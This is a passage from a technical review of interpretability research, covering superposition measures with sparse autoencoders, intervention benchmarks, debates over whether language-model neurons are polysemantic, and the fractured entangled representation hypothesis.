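1. Train an SAE on the activations of a layer with N neurons.
2. For each entry i of the SAE's code, add up the absolute value of zᵢ over many inputs. Divide by the total for all entries to get the entry's share of the activation, pᵢ.
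3. Compute the entropy of the shares, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.
4. The number of effective features is F = e^H.
5. The measure of superposition is ψ = F/N, the number of effective features per neuron.

Suppose four entries have shares of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 2 × 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits, so F is 2^1.75, or about 3.4. Four equal shares would give 4, and a single entry with all the activation would give 1. Rare and weak features therefore add less to the count than common and strong ones. If the layer has two neurons, ψ is about 1.7, which Bereska and colleagues interpret as superposition. If it has four, ψ is about 0.84.

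F depends only on the shares and not on the directions, so Bereska and colleagues go too far when they describe it as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. For example, if the three features at 120 degrees in two units have shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, then F is 1.9 and ψ is 0.95. That should mean no superposition, yet three directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular. It is safer to treat ψ as a measure of how widely a layer spreads its activity over the SAE's entries. Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing networks measured in the same way rather than relying on the absolute count.

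The measure also doesn't depend on the choice of axes. If an SAE finds the directions for colour and size, the aligned and rotated codes get the same ψ, although only the rotated code has polysemantic neurons. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also affects polysemanticity and the number of effective features differently. Earlier work had found that it makes neurons more polysemantic, because the network spreads each feature over several neurons in case some are switched off. Bereska and colleagues found that it cut the number of effective features by up to half. They suggest that the redundant copies take up room that other features would have occupied.

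To check the measure, they trained 100 toy networks of the kind Elhage and colleagues used, each of which squeezed 20 features through 5 neurons. They fitted an SAE to each network and compared the result with a reference value calculated from the network's own weights, finding a correlation of 0.94. They then varied the size of the SAE on a network with 64 hidden neurons. With a sparsity penalty λ of 0.1 or more, the measured number of features levelled off as the SAE grew. With λ = 0.01 it kept rising, and with λ = 10 the SAE suppressed the features altogether. The measured number therefore depends partly on the SAE's settings.

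The most persuasive check used small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. These tasks need all their features nearly all the time, so the theory predicts that superposition will not work. As the reversal network shrank from 45 dimensions, ψ rose from about 0.3 to 1. When it shrank further, the network began to fail at the point expected from its count of about 12 features, and ψ never passed 1.

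The estimates are less reliable for a real language model. Bereska and colleagues applied the method to Pythia-70M, a small model with 512 dimensions per layer. For one early layer, they report 5,600 effective features in the text, but their plot shows about 10,000. Either figure implies heavy superposition, with about 11 or 20 features per dimension.

Bereska and colleagues mainly applied their measure to adversarial training. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that superposition makes networks vulnerable because attackers can exploit the interference between overlapping features. If so, adversarial training should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues tested this by training networks of various widths on image datasets with 2, 3, 5 or 10 classes. With two classes, adversarial training instead raised the number of effective features, to as much as double. With ten, the number fell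 by up to 60 percent. The effect also depended on width. Single-layer networks with 8 units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, a deeper image network, the early layers lost up to half of their features and the late layers gained up to four times as many. The gains in the late layers disappeared when the researchers cut the network to a quarter of its width.

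Their explanation is that networks add features for defence when they have spare capacity and have to prune features when they don't. Some results do not fit this, such as cases where mild adversarial training raised the feature count and stronger training lowered it. The SAE could also distort the comparison. When a layer's activations double, the squared reconstruction error grows fourfold but the penalty only doubles, so the same λ is effectively weaker and the SAE may use more entries. Unless the activations are first put on a common scale, a change in their size could be mistaken for a change in the number of features. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with a universal fall in superposition.

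The count also dropped sharply when a network learning addition modulo 53 grokked. The drop is consistent with the network switching from storing many separate answers to using one rule, but the experiment used a single random seed.

This method assumes that each SAE entry corresponds to one feature of the network. F rises if the SAE splits one feature into several entries, and falls if it merges or misses features. The method also assumes that features are directions, that larger activations matter more, and that features contribute independently. *Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) avoids the first assumption by estimating the entropy of the representations directly, in models of up to 12 billion parameters. However, the entropy of the whole space does not identify individual features.

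### Fidelity and stability

SAE entries might be the wrong units, so it would help to have a test that applies to any candidate. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose one with two scores in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most K directions from some dictionary. These directions may belong to neurons, SAE entries or anything else.

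Fidelity is the R² with which these sums reproduce the activations.

Stability concerns whether two different sums can produce the same vector. With the three directions at 120 degrees, "red" plus "large" gives exactly the same point as a negative amount of "round", so nobody could tell from the activations which features were present. A theorem from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering signals from few measurements, rules out such ambiguity if

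μ < 1/(2K − 1),

where μ is the largest overlap between any two directions (the absolute cosine of the angle between them). The overlap in the example is 0.5. That is acceptable if only one feature is present at a time, since the limit is then 1, but not if there can be two, because the limit drops to 1/3.

Large dictionaries nearly always contain a few very similar directions, so Hu and colleagues relax the condition. Let K_q be the number such that a fraction q of inputs activate at most K_q directions, and let μ_q be the number such that a fraction q of pairs of directions overlap by at most μ_q. Stability is the largest q for which μ_q < 1/(2K_q − 1). They measure overlaps after rescaling the space according to the dictionary, because a change of coordinates can alter ordinary angles without altering the network's output.

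Neurons had high fidelity and low stability in the three language models that Hu and colleagues examined. Both results are almost built in. Neurons reproduce their own layer's output exactly, and in these models they are rarely exactly zero, so K is in the thousands and the permitted overlap is tiny. Publicly released SAEs were more stable but less faithful. Hu and colleagues then trained their own SAEs, including a new type called BiJumpReLU, which passes an entry only if it is above a learned positive threshold or below a learned negative one. These are some of the results for the language model Gemma 2 2B on text from Wikipedia:

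| SAE | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Public SAE (65,000 entries) | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| ReLU | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| TopK (keeps the 50 largest entries) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| JumpReLU (positive threshold only) | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| BiJumpReLU | 0.97 | 1.00 |

BiJumpReLU had the highest average on both scores in all eight combinations of model and dataset, two of which used image generators.

Stability depends heavily on K, which explains much of the table. A TopK SAE with 50 active entries has a limit of 1/99, or about 0.01. Random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space would have typical overlaps of about 0.02, and roughly 37 percent of pairs would fall under the limit, so the TopK SAE's 0.39 is close to what random directions would get. The same calculation gives 45 percent for the larger Gemma model, where the TopK SAE scored 0.49. If nearly all inputs used nine directions or fewer,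 random directions would reach a stability of 0.99. They would reconstruct the activations badly, so the two scores are informative together, but a high stability score alone mostly shows that the code is sparse.

A second problem is memorisation. A dictionary with a separate direction for each training example would need only one active entry at a time and would score 1 for both fidelity and stability on those examples, so high scores are convincing only on data not used in training. For the language models, the SAEs in the comparison had between 215,000 and 223,000 directions, and the Wikipedia runs trained them on 300,000 vectors per layer.

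The relaxed condition also weakens the guarantee. The 221,000 directions form about 24 billion pairs, so a stability of 0.998 still allows about 50 million pairs to overlap too much.

Hu and colleagues tested whether stable units are easier to interpret. For each SAE, they sampled ten units, collected up to ten inputs that activated each unit, and had a language model or a person find the largest group of those inputs with a common meaning. A unit's score was the share of its collected inputs in that group. Across 40 combinations of dataset, model and SAE type, stability and this score had a rank correlation of 0.71. Sparsity may explain part of this correlation, since a unit that activates on only one input automatically gets a perfect score.

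Even the units that passed both tests did not match human concepts one to one. Hu and colleagues compared them with HowNet, a dictionary that breaks word meanings down into about 2,500 basic components. Only about 1 percent of the components they tested corresponded to a single unit, and most corresponded to more than six. The network's features may be finer than human concepts, or the SAE could equally have split them up. We can't tell which from fidelity or stability.

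### Changing one feature at a time

A more direct test is to change a supposed feature inside the network and see what else changes. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark for this from facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Suppose a researcher claims to have found the part of a layer that stores a city's continent. The test goes as follows:

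1. Run the model on a sentence about Tokyo and record the value of the supposed feature.
2. Run it on "Paris is in the continent of" and overwrite the feature with Tokyo's value. If the claim is right, the model should now answer "Asia".
3. Make the same change while the model completes "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be French.

The Cause score is the proportion of trials in which the target attribute changes as intended. The Iso score is the proportion in which the other attributes stay the same. The Disentangle score is the average of the two. Adding dimensions to the feature usually raises Cause and lowers Iso.

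Huang and colleagues compared several ways of finding features in the language model Llama 2 7B. Their strongest methods were versions of distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a set of directions by trying out such swaps in training. The multi-task version also learns to leave the other attributes alone. The table gives Disentangle scores in percent:

| What the swap replaces | New entities | New prompts |
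|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE entries | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| A selection of neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Directions found by DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Directions found by multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

As a baseline, an intervention that did nothing would never change the target or disturb anything else. If the model already answers every prompt correctly, that gives a Cause of 0, an Iso of 1 and a Disentangle score of 50 percent. The SAE did slightly worse, which may be partly because its reconstruction is imperfect, so inserting it can damage other facts even if the right entries were changed. The SAE was also small, with 16,384 entries. Multi-task DAS did best, but its training objective was essentially the test, so its lead shows what directions can achieve with supervision and not that it would discover features without it.

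All five supervised methods struggled to change a city's country without changing its language, or its latitude without its longitude, although language and continent could be separated. The test counts every such link as entanglement, but whether these links are faults is debatable. If Paris were in Japan, its people would probably speak Japanese, so it may be sensible for a model to link the two facts.

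*SAEBench* (2025) adapts the test to compare SAEs with one another. It trains a mask that picks which SAE entries to copy from Tokyo to Paris, then averages how well the swap changes the target attribute and how well it preserves the others. Training the mask on these swaps makes an SAE less likely to fail merely because the wrong entries were chosen.

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) extended the approach from stored facts to steps in a computation. In one task, addition, they suppose that a model adding 17 and 25 has an internal variable for the carried 1, and they overwrite it with the value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. The answer should change from 42 to 32. Another task uses multiple-choice questions and treats the position of the right answer and its letter as separate variables. If they overwrite only the position variable, the model should choose the letter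 at the new position in the original question. The score is the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

One intervention test used large public SAEs and trained a mask to choose the entries. For the position of the answer, averaged over layers, the SAE entries scored 54 in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 63 for the layer's own coordinates and 76 for DAS. For the carried 1 in Llama 3.1 8B, the SAE entries scored 38, the layer's own coordinates 47 and DAS 54. In Gemma, all the methods scored between 31 and 33 on the carried 1. Uniformly low scores could mean that the variable is badly entangled or that the model does not add by carrying. An intervention test can only assess variables that the researchers thought of.

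The coordinates in this comparison belong to the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to be meaningful. A mask can still combine many of them into a subspace that holds the variable. SAE entries should do better because each is supposed to be a meaningful unit already, but on these tasks they did not. Mueller and colleagues call the question of which units are right "hotly debated and not currently clear". Until it is settled, a count of SAE entries reflects the SAE as much as the network.

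## Are trained networks as entangled as was thought?

Researchers built sparse autoencoders because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. In 2026, several groups re-examined the neurons of large language models and found most of them interpretable. These results weaken the claim that neurons mix unrelated features. They have much less bearing on fractured computation, which can occur even when every neuron has a clear meaning.

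### The case for tangled neurons

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image classifier that early interpretability researchers studied closely. It responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. According to the introductory guide AISafety.info, it does not appear to respond to anything that cats and cars have in common. In the same network, researchers found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and presented this as an example of superposition.

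Language models looked more entangled. Anthropic (2023) studied a small one-layer transformer and concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". As Cammarata recounts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), a rater scored that model's neurons on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project the same year found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

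### Reading the neurons again

Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the car circuit and started the OpenAI project. Cammarata now thinks the field misread its main examples. If the network had stored a car feature across the dog neurons, some later neuron would have to recover it from them, and none does.

More telling evidence comes from Cammarata, who retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100 percent. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. They did not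 respond to unrelated things, as they should have if superposition were the explanation. Whether a neuron is easy to interpret is still a judgement, but the first comparison changed only the architecture, so it is good evidence that the original network's neurons did not have to be so hard to interpret.

For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. A neuron in this model multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. The first acts as a gate, because a function brings its negative values close to zero. The second can have either sign, so the neuron's activation can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others. Each sign is called a pole, and the audits count poles rather than neurons. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that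 about 7 percent have two related jobs. Cammarata does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent.

Counting by pole makes the result look cleaner than counting by neuron. A neuron that was positive for cats and negative for cars would count as two poles, each with a single function. This is defensible, because the neuron affects the rest of the network in opposite ways for cats and cars. The original cat-and-car neuron would still count as mixed, though, because InceptionV1 uses ReLU and its neurons have only a positive pole. Part of the improvement in newer networks may come from their neurons having two poles, which can separate unrelated functions.

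Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what the essay calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron picks up new, related triggers during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its triggers were an arbitrary mixture. The training history explains why the triggers share a neuron, but editing the neuron still changes the response to all of them.

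### How much do weak activations count?

The 90 percent figure depends on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron that responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates from small samples that closer to 97 percent of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures.

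The choice of which activations to inspect can change what a neuron appears to represent. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on passages about cats and 3 on passages about cars, and passages about cars are ten times as common. An auditor who inspects only the strongest activations will conclude that the neuron represents cats, but one who adds up its activation over all the text will find that cars account for three quarters of the total.

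Ignoring weak activations is reasonable if the network barely uses them. Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of them. For every token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 percent to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent. If the loss started at 2.0, it would rise to about 2.06, which would lower the probability of the correct next token by about 6 percent on average.

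In this experiment, neurons are ranked by their activations on a single token, whereas the Titanic example compares one neuron's activations across many texts. Tigges and colleagues also made the second kind of comparison, and found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile of their own range or below the 3rd.

Sparse activity does not show that a neuron has one meaning. The cat-and-car neuron is sparse too, since most pictures contain neither. The same caution applies to an earlier paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE entries, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. This is a strong argument for tracing circuits through neurons directly, but it doesn't show what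 else those 100 neurons do in other sentences.

Tigges and colleagues therefore examined meaning separately. For a given neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drove its strong activations and which later neurons those activations affected, then grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect. One exception was a neuron for Colorado that also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Because they define a mode by the computation it supports and treat the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary, a neuron with one mode may still respond to texts on different subjects.

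They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A second model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The second model simulated the neuron's activation token by token. In the range of strong activations, putting the simulated values in place of the real ones recovered 73 percent of the damage done by switching the neuron off, measured against the most that could be recovered.
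- The descriptions were good enough to write new texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

A description can score well on the first test even if it misses part of what a neuron responds to. Suppose half of the passages are random, and the neuron responds to one pattern in 90 percent of its firings and to an unrelated pattern in the rest. A description that mentions only the main pattern can identify 90 percent of the real passages and reject all the random ones, for an overall accuracy of 95 percent. The simulation is more demanding because it has to predict how strongly the neuron fires, and the result has to work inside the model.

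### What a neuron adds to the output

All of this concerns what makes a neuron fire, but a neuron can also be studied by its effect. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that a transformer's neuron adds the same vector to the residual stream whichever inputs trigger it, scaled by its activation.

The companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that pushes the output towards the word "John" both when the model is recalling the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is recalling John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. The neuron's inputs mix religion with computer security, but it has one simple function when judged by its output. An automated description based on its inputs did not mention "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed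 two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

The words "at once" narrow this claim. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so it can promote one concept when its activation is positive and a different one when it is negative, without either case counting as a mixture. "John" also counts as a single concept in this result, though the apostle and the software share little except a name. Under Barez and colleagues' causal definition, the neuron would probably still be polysemantic, since switching it off should affect the model's answers about both.

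The measurement also relies on translating vectors into words. Shone and Dunlap do this with the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change at one layer affects the model's later computation and averages this over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions are so noisy that they corrupt the average. Noise in the translation could hide a second concept or make one appear that is not there.

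A practical test avoids some of these arguments about what counts as one concept. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons in open-weight models by what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output, then used them to detect harmful text and to steer the model's behaviour. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neurons are therefore useful without an SAE, at least for tasks like these.

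### Larger models and stranger texts

The sparsity result of Tigges and colleagues comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), extends it to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen are dense, meaning that every token passes through all the neurons, and six are mixture-of-experts models. Inneratom-ai found how many neurons per token each model must keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 percent.

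In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed still rose steeply:

| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
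| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The falling share supports the view that large models are sparse. The rising number means that fully explaining one predicted word involves more neurons in a larger model, even if each neuron is readable. Neither figure shows how many functions a neuron has, so the evidence in the reply does not fully support its title. At the end of November 2026, inneratom-ai was still planning the labelling study that would test Cammarata's 90 percent figure.

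The reply does show that the figure of 320 out of 4,096 understates the share of neurons needed. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested also has a shared expert, which processes every token, and they left it untouched. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons. If all the neurons are ranked together instead, 12 percent are enough to stay within the same limit on loss, which is still well below the shares for Gemma 3.

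The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are. A neuron in an expert receives only the tokens that the router sends to that expert, and if these are already similar, it has few unrelated tokens to respond to. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Sorting therefore seems to account for much of the apparent selectivity in those models. It may matter less in the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends less on the token itself, but inneratom-ai has not run the check on that model.

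These results also depend on the choice of texts. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that interpretability is supposed to explain unexpected behaviour, so descriptions that work on familiar text are not enough. The post lists other kinds of text the Goodfire methods should be tested on, including patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, system prompts, and prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. This is a serious concern for any neuron with a rare second mode. For example, the Colorado neuron will appear to have only one mode if tornadoes hardly ever come up in the test passages.

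The median score of 0 out of 14 and the 90 percent measure different things. The first comes from a tiny model with one layer, the second from a large modern one, and the raters, tools and thresholds all differ. The newer work is good evidence that, on ordinary text, the strong activations of most neurons in current models have one job that a person can describe. There is less evidence for weak activations and unusual text.

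Even if individual neurons are readable, there could still be superposition in the rest of the model. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, if 286,000 is 21.5 percent of the total. They all add their vectors to a residual stream with a few thousand dimensions. If the neurons represent many more features than the stream has dimensions, some of those features must overlap in the stream.

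### One picture, two networks

The work on language models examines units one by one, whereas Kumar and colleagues look at how a whole network builds up its output. They use networks that each draw a single picture. The network takes a pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture. A researcher can draw the activation of any hidden neuron in the same way. This shows everything the neuron does, so no threshold or sample of texts is needed.

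The comparison works as follows:

1. Take a network from Picbreeder, a website on which visitors bred pictures. It showed 15 pictures at a time, and the visitor picked one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then changed their weights at random and sometimes added neurons or connections. There was no target, so visitors followed whatever looked interesting.
2. Rewrite the evolved network as an ordinary layered one that performs exactly the same computation.
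3. Give a second network the same layers and random weights, and train it by gradient descent to reproduce the picture. Kumar and colleagues used 100,000 steps, each on all 256 × 256 pixels.
4. Compare the hidden neurons of the two networks, and see what happens to the picture when their weights change.

The main example is a roughly symmetrical skull, and the two networks' versions of it look the same. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The network has only 24 distinct activation maps, and its other neurons just pass these on from layer to layer. In the trained network, the maps have fine, irregular patterns, and the two halves of the skull do not match until the output layer.

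A weight sweep varies a single weight over a range and redraws the picture at each value. In the evolved network, one weight changes the height of the skull's mouth and another makes an eye wink, while the rest of the skull stays intact. In the trained network, the sweeps distort the skull and nearly always break its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues repeated the comparison with a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple network changes the angle of the stem. In the trained apple network, one weight changes both the apple's size and its stem, and another changes both the background and the stem's colour. The paper shows selected sweeps, but the researchers have published the complete set.

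The October 2026 revision tests two obvious objections. The first is that the trained network might be orderly along axes other than its neurons, as the rotated code for colour and size is. Kumar and colleagues redrew the activation maps along the principal components, the directions in which a layer's activations vary most. The trained skull network looked slightly more orderly, but still much less so than the evolved one. They also changed a whole column of weights in a random direction, which is equivalent to sweeping a single weight after a random rotation. The evolved network still produced sensible variations, while the trained one produced distortions. The second objection is that the disorder might come from the networks' mix of unusual functions, such as sines and Gaussians, but networks trained with ReLU alone showed the same disorder. Their maps for the skull contain recognisable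 skulls, overlaid with fine patterns that cancel out in the final picture.

After these checks, the difference is hard to dismiss, but its cause is less clear. The evolved networks produced the target pictures, so they have the advantage that a simple, orderly network can produce every target. They also have few connections, while the trained networks could use every connection between neighbouring layers. When the researchers tried gradient descent on the original sparse architecture, all three attempts got stuck, so there is no comparison between networks with the same connections.

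Gradient descent may not be the cause. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley that used NEAT itself to reproduce Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that aiming at a fixed target is part of the problem. Kumar and colleagues also emphasise the order of discovery. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and the 36th iteration, long before anything resembled a skull, and everything later built on it. The trained network, by contrast, was optimised to match the finished picture from the start.

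More data might also help. A network trained to draw thousands of different skulls would benefit more from storing their symmetry once than a network trained to draw only one. Kumar and colleagues suggest training on two, four, eight or more skulls, but have not done so. The comparison so far consists of three examples, and does not show how common the disorder is in networks trained on large and varied datasets, or whether a regulariser could prevent it. One attempt at such a regulariser is an auxiliary autoencoder.

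### Why readable neurons do not refute FER

Every neuron in a fractured network can be readable, just as fractured computation can produce a layer with one factor per unit. If a language model had one group of neurons for adding up office supplies and another for adding up animals, the neurons would all pass Cammarata's audit as clean. To detect the duplication, one would have to compare what the two groups compute.

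Shone and Dunlap found that one usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. The storage of a fact is therefore readable but spread over several paths. Whether this counts as fracture depends on whether the paths duplicate one another or contribute different pieces of the answer.

Kumar and colleagues mention that the experts in a mixture-of-experts model could separate unrelated functions, which would help, but also that several experts might each have to learn the same principle for their own tokens. If so, the sorting of tokens that makes neurons look selective could also cause duplication, and the network would become both more readable and more fractured.

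Readable neurons are, however, evidence against part of the hypothesis. Kumar and colleagues suggest that polysemantic neurons and superposition are probably consequences of fractured, entangled circuitry, and that they may explain why large models are hard to interpret. If most neurons have a single function, the hypothesis largely loses this support. Language models would also look rather unlike the trained skull network, whose neurons are not at all readable. So the 2026 results make the "entangled" half of FER less plausible for large models, but provide little evidence about the "fractured" half.

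### Is there fracture in large models?

Most of the evidence that Kumar and colleagues give for large models is behavioural. They look for a model that can do something in one context but not in a similar one:

- GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in three out of three trials. When the items were three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered 10 every time.
- In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list, but failed in all three attempts to do the same with the words of a sentence.
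- Its image generator could draw a man's hand with one extra thumb, but not an ape's.

These failures are suggestive, but each comes from a handful of trials with one or two prompts, and some have simpler explanations. Replacing words in a sentence is harder than replacing numbers, because changing one word can make its neighbour ungrammatical. GPT-4o did change "am" to "are" after replacing "I" with "you" or "we". Kumar and colleagues interpret this as entanglement between grammar and following instructions, but it could also be a reasonable habit applied in the wrong place. The models are also old, and GPT-4 already got the chicken example right.

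Kumar and colleagues reply that a correct answer does not prove that the fracture has gone, since the network trained to draw the skull also gets every pixel right. GPT-4 may have merged its ways of adding into one, or it may have seen enough examples to cover each case separately. That is a fair point, but if failures count as evidence for fracture and successes do not count against it, behaviour is a poor test of the hypothesis, and settling it requires examining the network's internal representations.

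Some evidence comes from inside trained networks. Researchers trained a transformer on legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it tracked the state of the board. Later work showed that it did so with many local rules, such as one that applies only when a player has just moved on square A4 and the next two squares are occupied. A person would use one rule for the whole board, so this is close to what Kumar and colleagues mean by fracture. Other studies found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, many of which apply only to numbers in a certain range. For example, Claude added 36 and 59 partly by making a rough estimate from numbers near 40 and 50.

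A collection of rules is fractured only if the rules repeat the same work in different contexts, rather than supplying different parts of an answer. The Othello rules seem to repeat the same work. The arithmetic is harder to judge, because estimating the total and separately calculating the last digit could each supply part of the answer.

The swaps that Mueller and colleagues used for addition could test this directly. An experimenter would record the carried 1 while a model adds up apples, insert it while the model adds up bricks, and check whether the answer changes accordingly. The hypothesis predicts that the model has a separate mechanism for each object, so the swap should work only between sums about the same object. If it also worked between apples and bricks, the model would be using the same variable for both.

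## Why would sparsity or a bottleneck disentangle anything?

The network trained to draw the skull matched the picture, but its internal representation was disordered because nothing in its loss favoured an orderly one. More data would not necessarily have helped. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that no method can recover the factors of arbitrary data from unlabelled examples alone. Many different codes explain the same data equally well, so a method needs some extra preference to choose between them. Sparsity and bottlenecks are two such preferences, and each works only if the data have a suitable structure.

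### The impossibility theorem

Suppose that each picture in a dataset depends on two or more independent factors z₁, …, z_d, all of which vary continuously. According to the theorem, there are infinitely many reversible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although every entry of f(z) depends on every factor. The proof constructs such a function:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, a number spread evenly between 0 and 1.
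2. Convert each percentile to the corresponding value of a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Rotate the result so that every coordinate mixes all the others. As with the rotated code for normally distributed factors, the new coordinates are still independent and normal.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

For example, suppose colour and size are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a ball has colour 0.9 and size 0.5. The normal values are 1.28 and 0. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives 0.91 for both, which step 4 turns into 0.82. If the colour changes to 0.5, both new numbers change to 0.5.

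A program that draws balls from their colour and size could also draw them from the two new numbers, by first undoing f. It would produce the same pictures equally often, so we cannot tell from the pictures which pair of numbers is the real one. A code that is disentangled with respect to one pair is entangled with respect to the other. Testing the units for independence does not help either, because the outputs of f are independent. The test could detect a plain rotation of evenly spread factors, but f bends the space as well as rotating it.

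The theorem covers arbitrary data, and real data may be easier to disentangle. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the proof ignores any structure in the real process that generated the data, and that some models may naturally converge to the true factors. Locatello and colleagues conclude that unsupervised disentanglement requires assumptions about both the model and the data. The model has to be biased toward certain codes, and those codes have to include the true factors.

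### Twelve thousand autoencoders

To test how well existing preferences work, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets. They compared six kinds of variational autoencoder, with penalties that limit the information in the code or discourage dependence between its units. They trained each kind at six regularisation strengths, with 50 random seeds per strength to vary things such as the starting weights. They scored the models on six measures of disentanglement, including MIG and DCI.

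On average, the choice of method explained 37 percent of the variance in the scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59 percent, and the remaining 41 percent came from the random seed. Because of the seed, a run with a poor setting often scored higher than a run with a good one.

This matters more because measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably identify the good runs. Another approach was to choose the setting that scored best on one dataset and reuse it. With the same dataset and score but a new seed, the chosen setting did at least as well as a random model 80.7 percent of the time. The figure fell to 59.3 percent with a different dataset, and to 54.9 percent, only slightly better than chance, with a different dataset and score.

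Stronger penalties generally made the units of the noisy code less dependent on one another, as intended. But the units of the code without noise, which researchers normally use, generally became more dependent. All the models had the same architecture with ten units, so other designs might do better. Even so, the study is strong evidence against relying on these penalties when there are no labels to check the result.

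### What a bottleneck can contribute

Most variational autoencoders assume that their units follow independent standard normal distributions. Rotation leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so nothing in this assumption makes the factors line up with individual units, as Galperin and Köthe (2026) explain in *From Core to Detail*. They also cite work suggesting that autoencoders with a strong information penalty sometimes separate the factors anyway because training indirectly favours decoders in which different units change the picture in perpendicular directions.

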